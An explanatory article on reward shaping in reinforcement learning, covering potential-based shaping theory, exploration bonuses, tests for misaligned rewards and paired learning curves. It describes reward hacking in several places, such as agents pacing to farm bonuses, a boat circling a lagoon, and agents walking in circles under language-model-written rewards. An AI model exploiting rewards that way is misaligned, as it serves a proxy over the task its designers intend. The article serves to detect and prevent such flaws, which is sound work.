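*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that, for Q-learning, potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the agent's initial action values. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects an entry after every step. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives the shaping reward and starts with values Q₀(s, a) to one that receives only the true reward but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

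Suppose one learner receives the shaping bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and another receives no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to each of its action values in state s. If both go through the same experiences, they make the same correction at every step, because the second learner's estimates for the next and current states already contribute the same two terms. Their tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most learners choose actions by comparing their values, so the two would behave identically. A designer with a table of values can leave out the shaping and add the potentials to the table at the start.

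A potential therefore helps as much as it would if it were used as the agent's initial value estimates. The ideal potential is V*(s), the best expected return obtainable from each state, because every state then has an optimal value of zero under the training reward and the agent has little left to learn. Klassen describes how Ng, Harada and Russell approximated V* for a gridworld in which each attempted move succeeded 80 percent of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, since each attempt makes about 0.8 steps of progress.

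Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that if the initial values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal for the first time. With high initial values in a deterministic environment, the time is only polynomial. A poorly chosen potential function can therefore make the optimal policy practically impossible to learn, even though it leaves that policy unchanged.

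Even the ideal potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used V* as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose tables started at 0 learned quickly, but those that started at −1 or 1 had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. Wiewiora's result helps explain this, because those agents in effect started with every value 1 too low or 1 too high.

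Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant c to the potential of every state except the final ones, which changes the shaping reward for each move between non-final states by −(1 − γ)c. This does not change the optimal policy or the ranking of the non-final states. In a gridworld with a reward only at the goal, agents learned the best route within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched their initial values. With neural networks in Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, only two of the constants tested produced agents that solved the task reliably.

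### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe if the shaping reward uses the potential at the time the agent is in each state:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The bonuses still cancel when the potential changes during learning, as long as the number added when the agent arrives in a state is the number subtracted when it leaves. If the program subtracts an updated potential instead, the two numbers may not match. Wiewiora's equivalence fails when the potential keeps changing, because no single table of initial Q-values can reproduce it.

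*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep refining its potential throughout training. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues use the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential, so nobody has to design one. They prove convergence for agents that store values in a table and report faster training on Atari games. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the method helped in some environments and made learning worse in others.

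#### A flaw in turning advice into potentials

Saying which moves are good is often easier than giving every state a number. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to turn any such advice, like the bonus for moving right or down in their grid, into a potential automatically. Their method learns a potential Φ(s, a) for each action in each state, adjusting it until the change in potential from one step to the next roughly equals the advised bonus.

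If the potential depends on the action, shaping lowers the value of each action by Φ(s, a). This amount can differ between actions and change their order, so the agent has to add the potential back before it chooses. Harutyunyan and colleagues believed the amount to add back was the potential's initial value. They set that value to zero, so they made no correction.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake. From time t onwards the shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), which depends on the current potential, so the initial value is right only for the first step. They tested the method on a four-cell grid, with bad advice that gave the agent a reward of 1 for moving away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents that added back the current potential converged to the best route, while agents using the original method did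 not, even when they explored more.

In tests with good advice, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The learned potential for advised actions becomes more and more negative, so adding back its latest value counts against the actions that the advice recommends. Behboudian and colleagues therefore keep the advice out of the reward and use it to bias the agent's choices by an amount that fades to zero.

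### Curiosity bonuses that the agent pays back

Many agents receive a bonus for exploring, such as a reward for entering places they have rarely visited. These bonuses depend on the agent's history, so a fixed potential for each state can't express them. The danger is the same as in the corridor, since an agent may keep exploring when it should finish the task.

Forbes and colleagues found a simple way to keep most such bonuses from changing the best policy. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when the program subtracts their discounted total. The bonuses then add nothing to the return, but they still encourage exploration along the way. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's future actions. It covers the common curiosity bonuses but excludes most rewards for keeping one's options open.

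They also tried taking each bonus back after a fixed number of steps, and subtracting the average bonus from each bonus to avoid one huge deduction at the end. They tested these variants in a gridworld where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The table shows the results for the largest bonus, with γ at 0.995.

| Exploration bonus | Training steps until the agent converged | Average episode length at the end |
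|---|---|---|
| None | never | 634.8 |
| Ordinary bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Taken back at the end | never | 634.7 |
| Taken back at the end, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Taken back after 10 steps, average subtracted | 1.19 million | 38.0 |

The three versions that take the bonus back all have the same optimal policies as the original task, so the theorem does not distinguish between them, but their training results differed. The agent learned nothing useful with one, settled on routes about a third longer than the best version's with another, and did well only with the last.

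The approach has also had trouble in a harder setting, the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent seldom scores at all without a bonus for exploring. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that neither version that takes bonuses back did better than the ordinary novelty bonus, nor did Behboudian and colleagues' fading method. Long episodes may be part of the reason, because with γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 received 300 steps earlier requires deducting about 20.

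Forbes and colleagues propose a replacement that changes a bonus only when the bonus would alter which action looks best. It beat the ordinary bonus in the same game. They prove that an ideal version, which knows the true action values, preserves the optimal policies even though its rewards need not have the potential-based form. This does not contradict the 1999 theorem, because the theorem's converse assumes no such knowledge of the environment. A real agent has only estimates of the action values, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are.

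### A humanoid robot learning to run

Most tests of potential-based shaping use small grids. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues) tested it on a simulated humanoid robot with ten leg joints. The baseline reward was mainly for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, with penalties for behaviour such as jerky movement and high torque. The paper then added three shaping rewards, for keeping the body upright, holding it at a height of 0.6 metres and moving the legs symmetrically. In the direct version, the robot received a bonus at every step for being upright, while in the potential-based version it received a bonus for becoming more upright and lost it by tilting.

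The researchers trained ten agents with each version and ten with no hints, then compared them on the baseline reward alone. The potential-based agents ended with slightly higher returns and learned slightly faster, though Jeon and colleagues call the gain in speed marginal. Their results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, against 1.905 for the direct hints and 2.025 for no hints. With only ten runs per group, the exact ratio between these variances is uncertain.

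The clearest benefit of the potential-based hints was that they were easier to tune. The researchers varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its normal value. When direct hints had large weights, the robot concentrated on the hint and did worse on the baseline reward, especially when the hint was to stay upright, since a runner naturally leans into turns. The potential-based agents were much less sensitive to the weight. They also ran at an average height of 0.639 metres, while the direct agents stayed at 0.596 metres, close to the hand-picked target. Agents without hints often developed an odd gait with their legs turned inward, so both forms of hint were useful.

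Jeon and colleagues made one change that technically gives up the guarantee. They set γ to 1 in the shaping reward but left it at 0.99 in the learning algorithm, because training was unstable otherwise. Discounting can give a potential-based bonus the wrong sign. At γ = 0.99, a rise in potential from 50 to 50.4 earns 0.99 × 50.4 − 50 = −0.104, so the agent loses reward for making progress. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous potential function has this problem for small enough changes. Some algebra shows how much the change departs from the theorem:

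Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is ordinary potential-based shaping. The rest is a direct bonus of 1 percent of the potential at every step, which is probably too small to matter much at the normal weights.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem compares policies, but it doesn't determine which policy a learning algorithm will reach. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) makes this point about potentials derived from a language model's judgements, and warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats the safety of shaping separately from its benefit, and finds only partial theory on the benefit. With a neural network and a limited training budget, an agent may stop at a poor policy it would not have reached without shaping.

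Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the choice of potential affects a neural network agent. In 160 training runs, agents had to cross a nine-by-nine grid while seeing only a small patch in front of them. A line of wall or lava with a single gap blocked the way, and stepping into lava ended the episode. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest open path. Both were −1 at the start and rose to 0 at the goal.

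In the lava grid, agents with the shortest-path potential learned faster than those with the straight-line potential or no shaping. The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit, presumably because it often points the agent into the lava instead of towards the gap. The evidence for the shortest-path potential is fairly good but not overwhelming, since each condition had ten runs and the weakest comparison only just reached statistical significance. None of the 20 agents given a bonus that rewarded progress without penalising retreat learned the task.

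The straight-line potential more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. The researchers had expected more deaths because of the end-of-episode correction. Lava is a final state, so its potential must be zero, and an agent that steps into it from a potential of −0.5 receives +0.5. The best step towards the goal from the same place earns only about 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal bring the same total bonus, so an optimal agent never chooses lava. An agent that has not yet learned the goal's value can still choose lava for the immediate bonus. For a real robot, crashes during training may matter as much as the final policy.

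Some agents with the shortest-path potential and the smaller field of view got stuck in loops in the wall grid and never learned. An agent that stays at the start receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.01 at every step. Without discounting, these rewards total 3.24 over 324 steps, while the true reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. With discounting, they total 0.96, slightly less than the 1 that every finished episode receives, so the theorem still holds. However, a designer who logs undiscounted returns would see a high shaped return for an agent that stays at the start. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that these rewards caused the loops, so they raised the potential by 1 to turn them into a small penalty, but some agents still got stuck.

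## Can a misaligned reward be found before an agent is trained?

A designer can find many bad rewards by hand before training an agent. A reward function gives a return to any trajectory, even an invented one, so the designer can make up trajectories and check how the function ranks them. The corridor table exposed the flaw in the +3 bonus this way, before any agent had learned to pace.

### Two drives that anyone could rank

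Knox gives the example of a car that receives a reward of +1 for each stretch of road it covers and −1 for crashing. If it covers four stretches and then crashes, its return is 4 − 1 = 3, while a parked car's return is 0. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, so the reward function ranks the two outcomes in the wrong order.

The test works for any task. The designer picks two trajectories, one of which people clearly judge to be better, and checks that the better one has the higher return. A single failure proves that the reward function is flawed, although it doesn't measure how badly. Knox considers this the most powerful method he knows for finding misalignment.

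Knox and colleagues tested reward functions from the driving papers in their survey by comparing the scores for a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten papers they had examined closely, and seven of those nine reward functions scored the crash higher.

The functions that Knox reproduces show some of the reasons. One, by Wang and colleagues (2020), gives −50 for either a collision or running out of time, so a car that never sets off receives the same penalty as one that crashes. The function by Min and colleagues gives up to 1 per step for speed in addition to its bonus for overtaking, so ten steps at 80 km/h offset the penalty for a collision.

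Knox and colleagues calculated these returns without discounting because they were testing the definition of the task. The learning algorithm's discount factor can change the answer. If the crash penalty in their example were 4.5 instead of 1, the drive's undiscounted return would be 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, and the parked car would have the higher return. At a discount factor of 0.9, the same drive would return 3.44 − 2.95 = 0.49 and rank above the parked car, because the crash comes last and is discounted most. The test is therefore worth running both without discounting and with the algorithm's discount factor.

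Knox also warns about reward clipping, which some algorithms use to limit every reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. If a designer sets −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving, clipping changes the collision penalty to −1, the same size as the reward for arriving.

The test can also reveal an outcome the designer forgot. If two drives differ only in how sharply the car brakes but have the same return, the reward function does not account for passenger comfort.

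### How much risk a reward accepts

In Knox's earlier example, with returns of 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, a drive with a 10 percent chance of crashing beats staying parked. The designer can calculate exactly how much risk such a reward function tolerates. Take a bad outcome A, a safe default B and a good outcome C. The *indifference point* is the probability p of getting C at which the gamble is worth the same as the default:

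G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

Here 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), so p = 5/6. The reward function favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six.

Knox and colleagues convert this probability into a distance, which is easier to judge. At p = 5/6, the car completes p/(1 − p) = 5 trips for every crash and covers half a trip before crashing, so it travels 5.5 trip lengths per collision. If trips are 10 km long, that is one collision every 55 km. Solving the equation for the penalty instead shows that a crash should have a return of about −1,000,000 if people would accept one crash in 100,000 trips.

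The two driving rewards that scored the parked car higher did badly on this test. One of them, by Isele and colleagues (2018), gives +1 for getting across an intersection, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step. If we ignore the small penalty per step, crossing has a higher expected reward than not crossing unless the car crashes on more than one attempt in eleven.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers, including legally drunk 16- and 17-year-olds, travel per collision. Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers would still be acceptable.

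The figure for the drunk teenager is rough. Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported collisions per kilometre for drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the added risk at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 percent or more. Many minor collisions go unreported, but even if the real rate were ten times higher, the strictest reward function would still tolerate 200 times as many crashes. Knox and colleagues exempt one of the nine reward functions from real-world safety standards because Jaritz and colleagues designed it for a racing video game.

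The method needs only a safe default and a risky alternative. In a video game, the default might be to finish the level now, and the alternative might be to look for more points and risk running out of time.

### Scoring a whole ranking

Both tests can prove that a reward function is flawed, but neither gives an overall score that a designer could use to compare two candidates. Muslimani and colleagues propose one, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks some trajectories, or gambles over trajectories, and the reward function ranks the same ones by return. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties:

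(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

The driving example has four items, which form six pairs: a completed trip, staying parked, a crash, and the gamble with a 10 percent chance of crashing. A person would probably prefer staying parked to the gamble, but the reward function ranks the gamble higher. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

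The coefficient counts disagreements without measuring how serious they are. If the reward function gave crashes a return of 0, four pairs would agree, one would disagree and one would be tied, for a coefficient of 0.55. That is not much lower than the original 0.67, even though the function would no longer penalise crashing. A crash penalty of 100 would raise the coefficient to 1, but an agent maximising the reward would still accept a crash on one trip in twelve, a trade-off that none of the pairs tests.

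Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if the trajectories in each comparison have the same starting states. The repaired corridor shows why this condition is needed. An agent that starts in cell 0 and takes six steps has a true return of −6 and a shaped return of 6. An agent that starts in cell 3 and takes one step has a true return of −1 and a shaped return of 2. Shaping reverses their order because the first agent has further to go and collects more bonus.

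People can rank only a few trajectories, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing ones that show clearly different behaviour. In Hungry Thirsty, the small gridworld that Booth and colleagues used, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200. Muslimani and colleagues took their trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards, so their version of the check involved some training. A designer could use human demonstrations instead.

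#### Does the score help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose repeatedly between two reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty task. Participants learned what the agent was meant to achieve from a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly made by an expert in the task. Each participant worked under three conditions. A choice counted as successful if agents trained on the chosen function did better than agents trained on the other.

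| Information about each reward function | Successful choices | Mental workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The function only | 65% | 3.19 |
| The function and its coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| The function, its coefficient and a plot of the two rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Random choices would have succeeded about half the time. The improvements in success and workload were statistically significant, but the apparent time saving was not, and the timing left out the work of ranking the trajectories. The conditions also favoured the coefficient, because the supposed expert's ranking came from the task's own performance measure and so contained none of the mistakes a real person might make.

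Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had chosen the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. All participants could see the returns that their current weights gave to both clips in a pair, and six also saw the coefficient.

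Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for the five participants in the control group. With groups this small, the evidence for better landings is weak (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test). The control group's mean and standard error were both 0.20, which would happen if one reward always worked and the other four never did. Participants who saw the coefficient also reported 30 percent less mental workload, though they adjusted the weights only slightly less often (44 times on average, compared with 50 without it).

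Muslimani and colleagues therefore also let a program choose the weights. They replace the count of agreeing pairs with a smooth function of the difference in returns, which an algorithm can maximise directly. In Lunar Lander this gave a 70 percent success rate, compared with 50 percent for the standard way of learning rewards from preferences, though the difference was not statistically significant. The game's default reward achieved 100 percent.

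### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If a designer already trusts one reward function, another approach is to measure how far a new one is from it. A useful distance has to ignore changes that don't affect which policies are best, such as doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping. Subtracting one function's rewards from the other's doesn't work because it counts these changes as differences.

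Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance of this kind called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first puts each reward function into a *canonical form*, a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, the canonical reward is

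R(s, a, s′) + γ × (average reward for leaving s′) − (average reward for leaving s) − γ × (average reward overall)

The averages are over random actions and random next states. If shaping raises the potential of s, every move out of s earns less reward. The average reward for leaving s falls by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change.

The repaired corridor gives a numerical check, with γ = 1. Its potentials are −12, −9, −6, −3 and 0, with an average of −6. The shaping reward for stepping from cell 0 to cell 1 is 3. The average shaping reward for jumping to a random cell is −6 − (−12) = 6 from cell 0 and −6 − (−9) = 3 from cell 1. The average for a jump between two random cells is 0. The canonical shaping reward for the step is therefore 3 + 3 − 6 − 0 = 0.

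*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) explains this cancellation by comparing potential-based shaping to a force field such as gravity, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on its start and end. It also gives another rule for choosing one standard reward function from each set of equivalent ones.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Rescaling a reward doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance.

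In an example from Gleave and colleagues, two gridworld rewards have the same best policy as long as every move succeeds, so training an agent on each might not reveal that the rewards differ. The distance between them is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, only one reward makes it worth taking a detour around a cliff.

Adding a constant to every reward also leaves correlations unchanged. This is harmless in a task that never ends, the case Gleave and colleagues assume, but not in one that ends at a goal, like Knox's gridworld. In such a task, a designer has to treat the goal as a state where the agent stays forever and earns 0, and include that state in the comparison.

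#### The need for a reference

Every such distance is measured from another reward function. Researchers with a benchmark can compare against its true reward, but most designers of new tasks have no true reward to use. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and putting more trust in a large group of rewards that agree, though methods that share a mistake would also agree.

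A designer who has written the true reward separately can compare the training reward with it. The distance between the two measures how much of the bonus goes beyond potential-based shaping. This comparison can't reveal a mistake in the true reward itself, but the crash and risk tests are useful for finding one.

#### A flaw in an unvisited corner

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They compared several rewards with the true one and then trained agents on each. They also designed a reward, Mirage, to fool EPIC. It equals the true reward almost everywhere but is higher near a false goal on the far side of the wall. The table shows each reward's distance from the true reward for two samples of moves.

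| Training reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, random and expert moves | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
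| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Among the four learned rewards, those with a small distance produced good agents. Mirage had a smaller distance than all four when the sample contained only random moves, because such moves rarely reached the false goal, but an agent trained on it did about as badly as the worst of the others. Adding the expert's moves extended the sample around the wall and exposed the flaw.

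Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on how much true return an agent can lose by optimising the other reward. The bound is the distance between the two rewards, multiplied by the size of the rewards and by a factor of at least 16/(1 − γ), which is 1,600 at γ = 0.99. It therefore guarantees little unless the distance is very small.

#### Later distances

The jump from cell 0 to a random cell is impossible in the corridor, but EPIC still uses the reward for it. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that this is a problem for learned rewards. A home robot's reward model has no training examples of the robot teleporting across a room, so the reward it gives that move may be meaningless. Their distance, DARD, uses a model of the environment to sample moves that are possible or nearly possible. Handwritten reward formulas are less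 affected because they define a value for any move.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) define a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment. They prove that a STARC distance gives both upper and lower bounds on the possible loss, and that EPIC gives neither when the loss is measured against the range of available returns. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance.

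The theory is harder to use in larger environments. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a potential-shaped copy of it as 0.90, when the correct answer is 0. They estimated the distance to the reward's exact opposite as 1.71. The estimates ranked the tested rewards in the expected order, but a designer could not have used them to decide whether one reward was close enough to another.

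*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) criticises STARC for needing estimates of future reward, which can take nearly as much computation as training an agent. It also finds that EPIC and DARD make large errors when the sample covers few of the conceivable moves. Such low coverage is common even in a small grid. With 100 cells there are at least 10,000 conceivable moves from one cell to another, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400. The paper proposes a distance that adds more averages to the canonical form to reduce these errors, and suggests using it to screen candidate rewards before training.

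### Flaws that a learner may not find

None of these checks can predict which flaws a particular agent will exploit, because that also depends on how the agent explores and learns, as the changes in rankings in Booth and colleagues' experiments showed.

Seven reward functions in the driving papers scored a crash higher than staying parked, yet Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the behaviour those papers reported, perhaps because trial-and-error tuning had removed them. A reward function with this flaw may therefore still produce a car that drives acceptably, at least with the algorithm and training time its designers used. A better algorithm could find a loophole that the original one missed.

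A reward that passes the tests can still be misaligned, since a designer can compare only the trajectories that someone has thought of. For example, OpenAI's researchers could not have checked the score of a boat circling in a lagoon without first imagining that behaviour. Knox and colleagues suggest that when an agent behaves oddly, the designer should edit the recorded trajectory as little as possible to remove the odd behaviour and compare the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably contains a loophole. If the edited version has the higher return, the reward ranks the two correctly and the agent may just need more training.

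## How are paired learning curves made and read?

Once the true reward and the shaping reward have separate functions, a designer can calculate both returns for any episode. Plotting them over training gives *paired learning curves*. If the agent starts neglecting the task to collect bonuses, the shaped return keeps rising while the true return stalls or falls. Knox and colleagues include reporting both returns among their remedies for unsafe shaping, and Knox calls the graph an "overfit" plot.

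The name refers to a standard graph in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. The graph shows the model's error, or loss, on its training examples and on a validation set that it never trains on. Both losses usually fall at first. If the validation loss then rises while the training loss keeps falling, the model is learning peculiarities of its training examples. In Knox's version, the shaped return corresponds to the training loss, because the learner optimises it directly, and the true return corresponds to the validation loss. The curves are upside down by comparison because the aim is to raise return rather than lower loss.

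Paired curves score the same episodes by both shaped return and true return, so they can expose a bad bonus. Unlike a validation loss, which applies the training measure to new data, they can't show that an agent has memorised its training levels unless the designer also evaluates it on new ones.

### Making the curves

1. Have the environment return the true reward and each shaping term as separate numbers at every step.
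2. Train the agent on their sum.
3. At regular intervals, freeze the policy and run a batch of evaluation episodes in which the agent does not learn.
4. For each of these episodes, add up the true rewards to get the true return, then add the bonuses to get the shaped return.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and plot the mean of each return with a band that shows how much the seeds differ.

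Returning the reward terms separately may take little work. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) used separate reward terms from eight standard test environments. All eight already calculated their rewards as sums, so the researchers only had to expose the terms.

Both returns should come from the same episodes, so that their difference is exactly the bonus the agent collected. With separate batches, a few lucky episodes in one batch could create a gap unrelated to the bonus.

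Frequent evaluation can take a lot of time. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained agents for 1.2 million steps to balance a pole on a cart, and ran 20 evaluation episodes every 4,000 steps. Each curve had 300 points, averaged over 20 seeds. An episode could last 200 steps, so evaluation could take as many steps as training. In their simulated robot tasks, where an episode could last 1,000 steps, evaluation could take five times as many steps as training. A designer with a slow simulator or a real robot would have to accept fewer points.

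The mean over seeds can hide large differences between runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a study of small language models trained to use search tools, plots each seed separately. With one reward function, performance collapsed between steps 130 and 190 on one seed, but on another seed the same function finished with the highest score of the run. Drawing a thin line for each seed behind the mean keeps such collapses visible.

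### Three checkpoints in the corridor

In the five-cell corridor, the true reward is −1 per step and the original, faulty bonus is +3 for each step towards the goal. Suppose the untrained agent mostly pushes left against the end wall, where it stays in place, and runs out of time after taking 20 steps towards the goal. After a little training, it reaches the goal in 10 steps, 7 forward and 3 back. Late in training, it has learned to pace back and forth, and reaches the goal on step 100.

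| Checkpoint | Steps taken | Steps towards the goal | True return | Total bonus | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 100 (no arrival) | 20 | −100 | 60 | −40 |
| Early | 10 | 7 | −10 | 21 | 11 |
| Late | 100 | 52 | −100 | 156 | 56 |

Both returns rise between the untrained and early checkpoints, so the agent has improved. After that, the shaped return rises by 45 more while the true return falls by 90. A plot of the shaped return alone would suggest steady progress. Evaluating the agent only at the start and the end would give a true return of −100 both times and miss the good policy in between.

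The size of the gap is a poor warning sign. It shrinks from 60 to 21 and then grows to 156. A large gap that stays constant is harmless because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant ranks every output as the true reward does. With the repaired, potential-based bonus, the same three episodes would have shaped returns of −88, 2 and −88, each 12 above the true return.

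The designer can spot the flaw earlier by adding a horizontal reference line to the graph that marks the shaped return of a run known to be good, such as a human demonstration. In the corridor, the direct walk has a true return of −4 and a shaped return of 8. The early agent has a worse true return, −10, but a higher shaped return, 11. The training reward therefore ranks 10 steps of dithering above the direct walk, and the designer can see this while both curves are still rising. Knox recommends the same comparison of two trajectories before training, but here the agent supplies one of them.

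### What the patterns mean

When both curves rise, the agent is getting better at the task and collecting more bonus. The true return may still fall later, as it does in the corridor.

If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, the learner is successfully optimising a reward that doesn't match the task. The designer should change the reward rather than the algorithm or the training time.

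A rising shaped return with a flat true return is harder to interpret. The agent may only be collecting bonuses or, as the designer intended, it may be learning skills that have not yet led to any true reward. If the agent's shaped return is above the reference line set by the good run, the shaped reward scores the agent's worse behaviour higher than the good run's. If it is below the line, the shaped reward ranks the two correctly, and the agent may need more training.

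When neither curve rises, the agent is failing to optimise even the reward it trains on. The likely causes are a problem with the learning algorithm, too little exploration, missing information in the agent's observations or a bonus too weak to guide it. The reward may also have a loophole, but the curves can't show one that the agent has not found. If both curves rise and then collapse together, training has probably become unstable.

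Most of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined did not report the returns needed for this diagnosis.

#### Reading the curves automatically

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, programmed two of these patterns as automatic checks. They had a language model write shaping rewards for MiniGrid, a collection of small gridworld puzzles. After 500 episodes of training, the program compared the mean shaped return with the agent's success rate. A return above 0.5 with a success rate below 20 percent triggered a warning that the agent might be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. If both numbers were below 0.1, the program warned that the shaping might be too weak. The language model then used these warnings to rewrite the reward.

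In one puzzle, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The language model had given it a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent learned to walk in circles. Its return was high, but it solved the puzzle only about 5 percent of the time.

The rules may also have given false alarms. On the KeyCorridor puzzle, removing the high-return rule raised the final success rate from 71 to 100 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the rule had been triggering unnecessary changes to rewards that worked. The evidence is weak, because each version had only three seeds and the unmodified method's success rate on KeyCorridor ranged from 35 to 87 percent across sets of runs. The explanation is still plausible, because the final training lasted 3,000 episodes, and an agent checked after 500 may have learned to earn bonuses but not yet to finish. A single pair of numbers can't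 distinguish that agent from one that will keep collecting bonuses and never finish, so it makes sense to watch the whole curve.

### What a control run adds

Both returns can rise even though the agent would have done better without the bonus. To check for this, the designer trains a control agent on the true reward alone, with the same algorithm and amount of training.

Wang and colleagues did this for all their tasks. In a puzzle where the agent has to get past a strip of lava, the control succeeded 64 percent of the time, and agents trained with the language model's first attempt at a reward 38 percent. The same way of writing rewards raised success in the larger version of the key-and-door puzzle, from 2 percent for the control to 58 percent for the shaped agents.

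The control has to have the full training budget, including any trial runs used to tune the bonus. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Wang and colleagues' control had a return of 453 after 1,000 episodes, close to the 472 that agents with a repeatedly revised reward achieved. But revising the reward had taken as many as 600 extra episodes. After 1,600 episodes, the control's return was 882.

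When a shaped agent makes no progress, a control can also show that the task is learnable. As a test, Hu and colleagues penalised their agent by 0.1 whenever it made the pole more upright. Agents trained on the sum of this penalty and the true reward performed poorly throughout, which could have suggested that the task was too hard. Without the penalty, the same algorithm had kept the pole up for about 170 of a possible 200 steps in one version of the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* recommends including deliberately bad shaping in safety evaluations. Bad shaping is also useful for checking that the logging works, since the designer knows in advance that the true return should be lower.

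The bonus may not be the only cause of a late fall in true return. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained language-model agents to gain higher privileges on Linux systems, with one unshaped and three shaped rewards. Success on new test scenarios eventually fell under all four rewards, while success in training stayed high. The unshaped agent's decline pointed to overfitting to the training scenarios. Without that agent, the researchers could easily have blamed the bonuses for the whole decline.

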